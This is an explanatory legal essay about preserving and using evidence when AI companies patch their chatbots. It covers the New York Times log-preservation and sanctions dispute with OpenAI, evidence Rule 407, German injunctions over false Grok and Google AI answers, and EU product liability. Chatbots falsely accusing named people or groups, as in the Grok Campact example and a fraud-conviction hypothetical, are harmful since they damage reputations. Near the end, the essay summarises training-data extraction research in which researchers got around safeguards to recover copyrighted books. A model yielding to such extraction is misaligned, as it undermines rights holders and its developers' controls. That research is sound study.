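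OpenAI (2025) took its objection to Judge Stein on 3 June. It argued that the publishers had no evidence of users deleting chats because they were infringing copyright, and that they had conceded their own examples did not show how an average user behaves. It also said that people confide financial and intimate details to ChatGPT and that complying with the order would take months of engineering. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for that reason.

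How much the deletions could matter depends on two numbers. If a share d of conversations was deleted, and copying was k times as common in those as in the rest, then:

true rate = rate in the kept conversations × (1 − d + dk)

The publishers' filing gives the share of conversations that were deleted, but the figure is blacked out in the public version. If 10% were deleted, and copying was twice as common in those as in the rest, the true rate of copying would be only 1.1 times the rate measured in the conversations that were kept. If copying was ten times as common, the true rate would be 1.9 times the measured rate.

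Wang had encouraged both sides to propose a way to check whether the deleted conversations differed from the retained ones. OpenAI later searched some recent logs under court order, but the results are redacted. Because copying turned up in only about one conversation per million, a comparison would need roughly 20 million conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

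The publishers say they had earlier proposed a narrower approach, in which OpenAI would search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. If OpenAI had kept only the matches, most users' deleted chats would have stayed deleted. OpenAI said it lacked the technology to do this. If that was wrong, OpenAI helped bring about the broad order that it then opposed on privacy grounds.

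The two sides agreed to end the arrangement in October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, presumably because of privacy law there. It also had to keep saving conversations from accounts linked to more than 80 website domains listed by the publishers, most of them apparently small news sites. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

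### Making the sample of 20 million

Keeping the logs did not give the publishers access to them. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. By July the request was down to 120 million, and OpenAI was offering 20 million.

OpenAI's reason was partly technical. Its engineers had to retrieve each record from offline storage, decompress it and remove personal details. OpenAI's Vincent Monaco estimated in August 2025 that removing the details from 20 million records would take three to four weeks, with one engineer working on it a fifth of the time. At that speed, 120 million records would have taken four to six months, unless OpenAI ran more of the work in parallel.

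The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the relevant ones, but in November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. When she refused to reconsider, she asked why OpenAI had paid to remove personal details from the whole sample if it never meant to produce it. She suggested that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic, unless there was some other reason, and wrote that these explanations did not "bode well for OpenAI".

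In a further appeal to Stein that December, OpenAI (2025) called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the requirement that discovery be proportionate. News Plaintiffs (2025) had told Wang that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext". Stein sided with Wang on 5 January 2026. He found the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome discovery.

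OpenAI had already produced the sample on 15 December, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool and added further layers to it, and described the result as "intentionally robust". Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week later, when only a week of fact discovery remained. The publishers say many redactions still covered their names and web domains.

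Redactions make copied text especially hard to find, because the software usually searches for unbroken runs of words. If it searches for eight-word runs and the redaction tool has blanked one word in 20 at random, about 66% of those runs would survive intact, compared with only 17% if the tool had blanked one word in five.

### The motion to punish OpenAI

The publishers had already accused OpenAI of failing to maintain its logs properly, as Lidgett (2026) reported in January in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the older conversations but put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law. Monaco testified again in April because Wang had found him poorly prepared the first time and faulted OpenAI's lawyers for obstructing the questioning. The publishers filed a much larger motion in July.

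News Plaintiffs make five main accusations. The right-hand column gives positions that OpenAI took at various points in the dispute.

| Subject | The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted logs | OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations and nearly all API logs after the suit began | It was following users' choices and its promises to business customers, and it kept tens of billions of conversations |
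| Compressed logs | On at least 24 occasions it compressed logs, which made them unsearchable | Retrieving them is slow and expensive |
| Substitutions | It replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample | A "processing error" explains 731,402 of the replacements |
| Search tools | It denied having tools that it had already used on both training data and logs | Its tools did not do what the publishers were asking for |
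| Redactions | It made the sample useless until discovery was nearly over | It was protecting users' privacy |

The New York Times (2026), which is a party to the case, reported that its lead lawyer said OpenAI had "lied" to the court and the public. OpenAI answered the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it accused the publishers of attempting an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

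The complaint about compression looks weak under Rule 37(e), since OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million from the compressed archive. Information that a company can retrieve isn't lost, even if retrieving it is expensive. But OpenAI has told the publishers that it can't recover the deleted conversations. For those deleted between January and May 2025, OpenAI can point out that Wang had declined to order wholesale preservation, which makes it harder to call the deletions unreasonable. It has no such ruling for those deleted in 2024, when the Times's letter was the main warning.

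The loss of the API logs may be more serious. OpenAI must have known they were relevant, since it had searched them for the Exhibit J examples. Outsiders now have no records to estimate how often developers received such copies.

The publishers also argue that OpenAI considered obeying the order of 13 May, decided it would be hard and took no steps. That is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which their lawyers signed and which refers to data tables OpenAI created in response to the order. They may mean only that OpenAI failed to protect the conversations chosen for the sample. Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. The dates of those deletions matter because deleting a chat after 26 September would not have broken the order, though it might still have breached the general duty.

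The substitutions alone probably did not change the results much. If the missing tenth had contained copied news passages at ten times the sample's rate of 1.2 per million, the intended sample's rate would have been about 2.3 per million. For that rate to reach 12, copying would have to have been about 90 times as common in the missing conversations as in the rest. However, the publishers' expert thinks the replacements left out too many conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. That would matter more, because neither of the older sets of logs contains any such conversations.

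The two accounts of the search tools may conflict less than they seem to. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of output logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. By then, Project Giraffe already had 78 million conversations and had run searches connected with copying. That was less than 1% of the full set of tens of billions, and a tool that works on a prepared collection might well fail on a compressed archive. So OpenAI may have been right that it couldn't search everything. It is harder to see why it couldn't search a sample of 120 million, or why it didn't mention the collection it already had.

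The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, declare that the logs show widespread copying, tell the jury about these findings, and make OpenAI pay the publishers' legal costs. They would still use the sample to show how ChatGPT works. Barring OpenAI from presenting it as representative would fit the alleged harm fairly closely. Declaring that copying was widespread would go much further, since the publishers now have 88 million older conversations to test. A judge would probably want strong evidence of intent first. The publishers say the intent is plain because OpenAI denied it could search the logs while it continued to delete them.

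Plaintiffs must preserve evidence too. OpenAI says that the Times secretly deleted evidence of its own extensive use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court.

No ruling on the July motion appears to be public. On 11 November, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and would soon consider fair use.

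### Studies made at a lawyer's request

A company facing a suit has good reason to find out how often its chatbot gave the disputed answer and whether a patch worked, but it may be able to withhold the results. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers tests run to prepare for a lawsuit. A careful company will therefore have its lawyers commission any such study.

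The publishers ran into this problem or a similar one with OpenAI's tests of its models. The court declined for now to make OpenAI hand over the tests it had run since the litigation began. It also declined to make OpenAI list them on a privilege log, which records the documents a party is withholding and why. Without that list, the publishers can't tell how many tests OpenAI withheld or whether privilege was the reason. OpenAI did hand over some additional Giraffe tests after the publishers questioned Monaco about them in April.

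Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. OpenAI's lawyers may withhold a memo on how well a filter works, but privilege does not cover the filter's code, the list of blocked passages or the date the filter went live, because these existed whether or not a lawyer asked about them. It also usually does not cover tests that a company would have run anyway, such as the checks before a release.

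Wang has read the protection narrowly in this case. In October 2025 she reviewed internal messages about training data and the deletion of books that OpenAI had taken from Library Genesis, a pirate library. She found that most of the requested documents did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

The next month she went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over all its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she thought the messages could help show willful infringement, for which damages are higher. OpenAI claimed it had acted in good faith, and LegalReader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her as saying that a jury was "entitled to know the basis" for that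 claim. OpenAI asked Stein to overturn the order, and Class Plaintiffs (2025), representing the book authors, opposed the request in December.

The same reasoning could apply to a patch. If a company tells a jury that it fixed an answer promptly and in good faith, the plaintiff can argue for the right to see its lawyers' messages about the fix. A company is less likely to have to hand over those messages if it makes no claim about its state of mind.

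Deleting an old model can also make it harder for a company to withhold its private test results, because the plaintiff can more easily show a substantial need for them. The plaintiff could hire an expert to test the old version if it still existed, but once it is deleted, the company's results may be the only measurements of it.

### Giving an expert access to an old model

Companies are unlikely to give a rival's expert a copy of their model weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. The expert could instead work on the company's premises, send prompts through a private connection, or use a frozen copy held by a neutral third party.

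The publishers' inspection of OpenAI's training data suggests how the first arrangement can go wrong. From late 2024, their lawyers and experts worked in a single secured room in San Francisco, on computers OpenAI provided. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and that it shut down searches still running.

In November 2024 the publishers suing OpenAI told the court that its engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested to the machine's setup had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. It said no data was lost because the searches could be run again. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. An agreement to test an old model would need to settle in advance what software to use,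 how long the runs will last and how to back up the work.

Sending prompts remotely is simpler, and it costs little in one person's dispute. If the company charges $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, an expert who replays a 10,000-token conversation 1,500 times and gets a 500-token reply each time would spend about $45. At the same prices, the publishers' 250 million test prompts would cost about $1.6 million if each prompt and each reply were 500 tokens long.

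A retired model also needs its own computers. If it runs on eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, a week of access costs about $4,000, which is probably less than the expert's fees. More seriously, the company can see every prompt and so learns what the other side is testing. The parties could agree that only a neutral technician may read the logged prompts.

If the company keeps a frozen copy, it could give the other side a hash of the files on the day the litigation hold begins, so the expert can later check the files against it.

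### Why the weights are not enough

Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models with significant internal use from then on. Its reasons, which were unrelated to lawsuits, included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have made a comparable promise, although both have published the weights of some models, which anyone can save. OpenAI still has a legal duty to keep evidence, but that duty covers only what is relevant to a particular dispute and normally ends when the dispute does.

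Anthropic's promise covers weights, not the whole chatbot. To recreate an answer, an expert also needs the parts around the model:

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, with the date of each edit | The model may refuse more or less often than it did for the user |
| Filter code, lists and thresholds | The test counts answers that no user would have seen |
| Saved memories and earlier messages | The model lacks facts or moods that shaped the original reply |
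| Web pages fetched for the answer | The model answers from today's web, or from nothing |
| Temperature and reasoning settings | The rate of false answers can shift for no visible reason |
| Records of which version served which users | The expert may test a model that the user never reached |

Some of these settings are public. Anthropic, for example, publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, but not the full workings of its filters. Most other settings exist only in a company's internal records, and engineers may overwrite a filter list or routing table many times a year without thinking of it as evidence.

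An expert who has the weights and a good log can sometimes work out missing details, such as which version of the model wrote a reply. The expert loads the logged conversation into several saved versions and calculates how probable each one makes the reply the user got. If the right version gives the tokens probabilities that are 5% higher on average (using the geometric mean) than another version does, the advantage compounds. The odds favor the right version by about 130 to 1 over a reply of 100 tokens, and by 1.05^1000, or roughly 10^21, to 1 over 1,000 tokens. The expert could compare candidate system prompts in the same way.

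The method can only compare versions that somebody kept, and it can't distinguish two versions that differ only in an output filter, because they would give the same probabilities. It also needs the full logged reply, so it would not work on a conversation with 950 redactions.

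## Using the fix in court

A plaintiff who can prove that a company fixed an answer may still not be allowed to tell the jury. US courts restrict evidence of such fixes, partly because jurors might treat a fix as an admission of fault. A fix can also make an injunction harder to get, since the company can argue that there is nothing left to forbid.

### What Rule 407 keeps out

A "subsequent remedial measure" is a step someone takes after a harm that would have made the harm less likely if taken earlier. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using such a step to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may admit it for other purposes, such as impeachment (attacking a witness's credibility) or, if disputed, showing who owned or controlled the thing that caused the harm or whether a precaution was feasible.

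The drafters gave two reasons. The first was that a repair isn't really an admission of fault, because a careful company might also make one after a pure accident. They cited an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. They thought this reason was too weak by itself, since the company might have been at fault. They relied more on the second reason, which was that people should not put off making something safer for fear of helping the other side in court.

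Critics doubt that the rule has this effect. *The Exploding Pinto* points out that there are no data on whether people would make fewer repairs without it, and that most individuals have probably never heard of it. The second point doesn't apply to large AI companies, whose lawyers certainly know the rule.

The rule covers much more than repairs. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* lists safety devices, new company rules, changed warnings and firing an employee, so a block, a filter or an edited system prompt should easily qualify. The rule generally doesn't cover reviews carried out after an accident, so a jury might hear about a company's study of how often its chatbot gave a false answer, unless privilege protects it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes that courts there also exclude the results of a defendant's own investigation.

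Rule 407 limits what a jury hears but doesn't limit discovery. *Navigating the Boundaries* (Schuchard, 2026) describes a Minnesota trademark case in which a company refused to explain why it had stopped using a disputed mark. The court ordered it to answer because the rule governs trials. A plaintiff can also use discovery to learn when and why a company patched its chatbot.

### A block one week after a complaint

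Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer on 1 March that a job applicant has a fraud conviction. The applicant complains on 3 March, and a second employer gets the same answer on 6 March. The company blocks the answer on 10 March. On 1 June the chatbot repeats the accusation to a third employer in new wording, and the company blocks that version on 8 June. The applicant sues in federal court over all three answers.

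The table shows what the applicant could use to prove that the company was at fault for each answer:

| Date of answer | Complaint of 3 March | Block of 10 March | Block of 8 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No, it came too late to show what the company knew | No, because of Rule 407 | No, because of Rule 407 |
| 6 March | Yes | No, because of Rule 407 | No, because of Rule 407 |
| 1 June | Yes | Yes | No, because of Rule 407 |

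The applicant can tell the jury that the company had known about the error for three days when the chatbot gave the answer of 6 March. Rule 407 doesn't affect the complaint, because a complaint is not a remedial measure. If the company accepts that it could have blocked the answer sooner, the jury should not hear that it blocked it on 10 March. The rule's drafters expected defendants to make this concession to keep the evidence out.

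If an engineer testifies that blocking the answer was impossible, the applicant can respond that the company blocked it four days later. The drafters cited a plane crash suit in which the court admitted evidence that a manufacturer later redesigned a part, to show that a safer design was feasible.

A careful witness would say that blocking was possible but unwise, perhaps because it would also suppress true answers about other people with the same name. Schuchard describes how a court relied on a similar distinction in *Tuer v. McDonald*, a 1997 Maryland case. Doctors had stopped giving a patient a blood thinner before heart surgery and did not restart it when an emergency delayed the operation. He died, and the hospital changed its procedure so that patients would stay on the drug until they reached the operating room. The court kept the change from the jury because the doctor had never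 claimed that restarting the drug was impossible, only that it had seemed inadvisable. The court also found that the new procedure did not impeach him, because it did not suggest that he had been dishonest about his earlier judgment.

The answer of 1 June is different because the first block, in March, came before it. According to the drafters' note to a 1997 amendment, the rule covers only measures taken after the harm that led to the suit. The applicant can tell the jury about the March block and argue that the company knew about the accusation, could act and failed to check that its fix worked. Starbuck says Meta had restricted its chatbot months before its voice feature repeated false claims about him, so he could have made the same argument, but the case settled.

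This reasoning treats each answer as a separate harm. If a court saw one continuing harm that began on 1 March, the company could argue that both blocks came after it. Even if each answer is a separate harm, the same jury would have to consider the March block for one answer and ignore it for two others. The judge could instruct the jurors to do that, or could exclude evidence of the block altogether under Rule 403, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs the value of the evidence.

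Keene says Google apologized to him. Rule 407 would not exclude that apology, because an apology isn't a remedial measure. Rule 408 might exclude it if Google apologized while trying to settle a disputed claim.

### Changes made for other reasons

Federal courts disagree about whether the rule covers a change that wasn't a response to the injury. McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* compares two cases about medical products. In *Chlopek* (2007), a woman lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously. The manufacturer later warned users not to wear it for more than twelve hours a day. A federal appeals court kept the new warning from the jury and said the manufacturer's motive was irrelevant. In *Davol* (2021), a suit over a hernia implant, a trial judge in Ohio required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure. He reasoned that the rule could otherwise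 cover a change made ten years after the injury. McQuillan prefers the Ohio judge's approach.

This disagreement could matter a great deal for chatbots because they change so often. Under *Chlopek*, Rule 407 covers any later change that would have made the harm less likely, so it doesn't matter whether a patch or drift stopped the false answer. Under *Davol*, a company that wants to keep evidence of the change out of court has an incentive to call it a patch, and the plaintiff has an incentive to call it drift, which reverses their usual positions. A company that has publicly described its safety work as independent of any lawsuit, as OpenAI has, could find the *Davol* test harder to meet.

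### Strict liability in California

California's version of the rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars using later measures to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", as quoted in Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*, but does not mention defects. In a strict liability claim, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

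The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed its gearbox, which was made of an aluminum alloy. The manufacturer said the gearbox had broken on impact. The jury heard that the company had switched to malleable iron three years after the accident, and it awarded Ault $700,000.

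The court upheld the verdict and held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. It thought it unrealistic that a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would leave a defect in place, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from citing the repair. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that selling a defective product is itself culpable conduct and that a later change proves little because carmakers alter hundreds of things in each year's model.

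*Ault* could help the families suing OpenAI in California's state courts. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines could use the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025 as evidence that the version their son Adam used was defective, though not as evidence that OpenAI was negligent. A federal court applying Rule 407 would exclude the controls as evidence of either. Neither the state nor the federal rule would exclude the weaker self-harm guidelines that the family says OpenAI adopted two months before Adam's death, because that change came before the harm and was not a safety measure.

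The court's argument about mass production fits these cases well. A company with hundreds of millions of users has strong reasons to make its chatbot safer whatever the rules of evidence are. The argument is less convincing for a false answer about one little-known person, because the company might face only one lawsuit if it does nothing. But Clark's objection is stronger for chatbots than for cars, because a company may update its model several times a year, and most of the changes will have nothing to do with the plaintiff's complaint.

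### Copyright and other intellectual property

Rule 407 grew out of accident cases. Federal courts disagree about whether it also covers intellectual property, but most that have considered the question apply it. A maker of replacement grilles removed General Motors' logos from them after GM sued. An appeals court agreed in 2006 that GM could not use the redesign to prove an intent to copy. In 2013 a federal judge in New York applied the rule the same way to a company that had deleted allegedly false statements from its website after being sued. That ruling may be the closest precedent for removing a chatbot's false answer. No published ruling appears to apply Rule 407 to a chatbot.

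A few courts disagree. Until 2011, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applied to harm "allegedly caused by an event". In 2008 an Illinois federal court let in a company's revised sales brochures because misleading advertising was not a traumatic "event", such as an accident. The current rule refers only to an "earlier injury or harm", but the committee that rewrote it in 2011 said it meant to change only the style, so the Illinois ruling may still apply. In 2015 a Hawaii federal court held that the rule did not apply in a patent case.

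In *Remedial Measure Evidence Use In IP Cases Needs Clarity*, Bijanki and Muffo (2020) propose dropping Rule 407 from these cases and letting judges weigh the evidence under Rule 403. They argue that companies need little encouragement to stop infringing, since nobody's physical safety is at stake. Schuchard would generally apply the rule, because jurors are just as likely to mistake a redesign for an admission. Both points are reasonable, but the majority position is somewhat easier to defend because the second point applies to any kind of lawsuit.

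If the New York Times's case goes to trial, OpenAI could ask the judge to stop the publishers from using its filter as proof that it knew it was infringing. Even if the judge agreed, the publishers might still be able to mention the filter. If OpenAI told the jury how rarely ChatGPT copied articles, they could use the filter to explain why the rate might have been higher before. They would be using it to rebut a statistic rather than to prove fault. The filter also isn't a subsequent measure for passages that ChatGPT copied after OpenAI switched the filter on.

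### How mock jurors react

The rule is based on the assumption that jurors give too much weight to a repair. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao, 2019) reports two experiments that Chao ran with Kylie Santos to test this. More than 1,700 people recruited online each watched a narrated presentation of a trial, about 15 to 17 minutes long, and gave a verdict.

In the first experiment, a tenant had fallen down a steep staircase and sued the landlord. There were five versions, and each added something to the one before:

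1. The basic case.
2. The landlord argued that a safer staircase was not feasible.
3. The jurors learned that the landlord had later added a landing.
4. The judge told them to use this for one purpose but not another.
5. The judge also explained that the law wants to encourage repairs.

The second experiment had four versions of a suit by an injured snowboarder, whose snowboard's manufacturer had later redesigned it.

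In both experiments, plaintiffs won more often when jurors heard about the repair, and the effect was larger in the staircase case. The short instruction made no clear difference in either case. The longer one reduced the effect in the staircase case but did not eliminate it. It also seemed to reduce the effect in the snowboard case, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Damages moved the other way in the snowboard case. Chao reports in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000 when jurors heard about the redesign, while the share of blame they put on the snowboarder rose from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.076 and 0.11), but the amount the snowboarder would receive after a deduction for his share of the blame did fall significantly (p = 0.04). Applying the average deductions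 to the average damages gives a drop from roughly $214,000 to $140,000. His chance of winning would have to rise by about half to make up for that, for example from 40% to 61%.

Chao suspects that jurors saw the manufacturer as less blameworthy because it had redesigned the board. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect barely reached significance and did not appear in the staircase case. Neither experiment involved software or a damaged reputation. Still, a company that fixed a false answer within days might want to tell the jury about the fix, particularly if it expects to lose and mainly wants to limit the damages. Rule 407 would not bar this evidence, since the company would not be using it to prove its own fault.

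### When the company says it has already stopped

A claim for damages survives a fix because it concerns past harm. An injunction controls what the defendant does next, and a federal court has no power to grant one once the dispute is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. A defendant could abuse this rule by stopping the disputed conduct when sued and resuming it after the judge dismisses the case.

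The US Supreme Court guards against this with its "voluntary cessation" rule. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a defendant who has stopped must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. A binding promise can be enough, as in *Already v. Nike* (2013), where Nike ended a trademark dispute by promising never to sue its rival over the rival's existing shoe designs or close imitations of them.

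An unannounced patch is much weaker than such a promise, because the company can remove it and the next update might undo it by accident. Testing can't rule out a recurrence either, because a rare answer may not appear in hundreds of runs.

Even if the case survives the fix, the plaintiff must still show a real danger of repetition to win an injunction. The Supreme Court described this in *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953) as more than a mere possibility. A company with a good patch might therefore fail to get the case dismissed as moot and still persuade the judge that no order is needed. In defamation cases, American courts are also reluctant to forbid speech in advance, though some will forbid a defendant to repeat a particular statement after finding it false.

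### Germany's presumption of repetition

German courts make it harder for a company to avoid an injunction by fixing the answer. They normally presume that a company will repeat a proven infringement unless it signs an undertaking to pay a penalty for each new breach. The court applied this presumption in GEMA's suit over song lyrics.

Press accounts of the Munich publishers' case against Google reported that Google had not corrected its AI summaries after the publishers complained. The judgment, LG München I (2026), gives more detail. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The publishers filled it in, and they say a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

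By the time of the judgment, the searches produced different summaries, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The publishers argued that the risk of repetition remained because Google had not signed an undertaking. Despite the changed summaries, the court issued the injunction, covering eight of the ten statements the main publisher had complained about. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

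In an earlier case, xAI had not removed the answer, so the court did not need to consider whether deleting it would have been enough. On 6 August 2025, Grok told a user on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding. According to LG Hamburg (2025), xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to support the claim. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for what Grok posted and issued a preliminary injunction on 23 September, with the same maximum fine. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim. Deleting one post would not ensure that, because Grok could repeat the claim to another user.

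Signing an undertaking is risky for a company whose chatbot gives varied answers to the same question. Even if the company tests a patch 3,000 times without seeing the false statement, the statement could still appear in as many as 0.1% of answers. At that rate, the company would break its promise about ten times a year if users asked the question 10,000 times. It would normally owe a penalty only if it was at fault, and careful testing would help its defense. Even so, the company may consider it safer to block every answer about the person than to try to correct the false one.

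### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A European family in the Raines' position might use it, but the directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or copyright infringement.

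Under the old directive, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defense for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if the updates are within the manufacturer's control. An AI company that runs its own chatbot nearly always has that control, so it could be liable for a harmful update or for failing to release a safety patch.

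The directive also has a counterpart to Rule 407. A court can't find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came out later. But the directive doesn't keep the update out of evidence, so a claimant can still rely on it together with other proof.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise. The company has to disclose only evidence it still has, so a company that has already deleted the old model might avoid this presumption. The claimant could then rely on a second rule, which requires the court to presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that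 it is likely.

Which rules apply could depend on which version of a chatbot caused the harm, because the old rules still govern products that were on the market before the deadline. A company might argue that a chatbot launched in 2025 remains the same product after many updates. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

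Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts would have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

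## What patching does to published research

Someone suing an AI company can ask a judge to make it hand over logs or keep an old model. Researchers who publish a finding about a chatbot usually can't, so once the company patches the behavior they described, their own records may be the only evidence for the finding.

### What a study claims

The damage a patch does to a study depends on what the study claims. A test of voting questions, for example, could support a claim about what one chatbot did during the test, what it does now, or what chatbots tend to do:

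| Claim | Example | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | In October, this chatbot got a third of voting questions wrong | Still true, but others can check it only from saved records |
| Current | This chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong | Possibly false until someone tests again |
| General | Chatbots are unreliable on voting rules | Depends on other chatbots and later versions |

Nobody can repeat a test on the same chatbot once the company has changed it, but anyone can regrade the original answers if the researchers published them. Claims about how a chatbot behaves now go out of date fastest, and other changes to the chatbot can make them false even if the company never hears of the study.

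One company's patch doesn't refute a general claim, but the claim needs support from several systems. The most durable support comes from models with public weights, because anyone can repeat the test on the same version. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta published. But a downloaded model lacks the filters and refusal training of a commercial chatbot, so the result doesn't show what such a chatbot would give its users.

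### Telling the company first

People who find a security flaw in software often tell its maker privately and wait 90 days before publishing. Some AI researchers do the same. The delay gives the company time to protect users, but the behavior may be gone by the time readers try to reproduce it.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) described a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop acting like a chatbot and output text from its training data at 150 times the normal rate. They told OpenAI about it on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. Within about a week, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was responding to such requests with a warning about its terms of service.

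Blocking one kind of request doesn't remove the memorized text, as the researchers pointed out. They also supported their general claim by recovering gigabytes of training data from models that anyone could download, such as Pythia and GPT-Neo. Seven of the ten authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. The first page of the paper lists their affiliations, so readers could take them into account.

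Ahmed and Cooper's team, from Stanford and Yale, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and tried to get the rest. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in one run with each model, counting only long stretches that matched the book almost word for word:

| Model version | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
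|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These results are not typical. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, and most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books still recovered no more than 10% of the text. They also used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models.

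They notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September, and all but xAI acknowledged the notice. On 29 November they saw that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Anthropic had released several newer models by then, so it probably removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as part of a routine replacement. Still, the paper's most striking figure came from a model that people could no longer choose in Claude's interface when the paper appeared. Readers can't tell from that result whether a newer Claude would also reproduce 95.8% of the book.

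The dated claim is also hard to check. Ahmed and colleagues released full comparisons of Claude's output with the original text for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. Doing the same for Harry Potter would have meant publishing most of the novel, so outsiders can't check its score without private access to the researchers' files.

Lawyers have reason to want those files. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in suits against Anthropic and Meta over whether companies may train AI on books. Both judges observed, as Ahmed and colleagues note, that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

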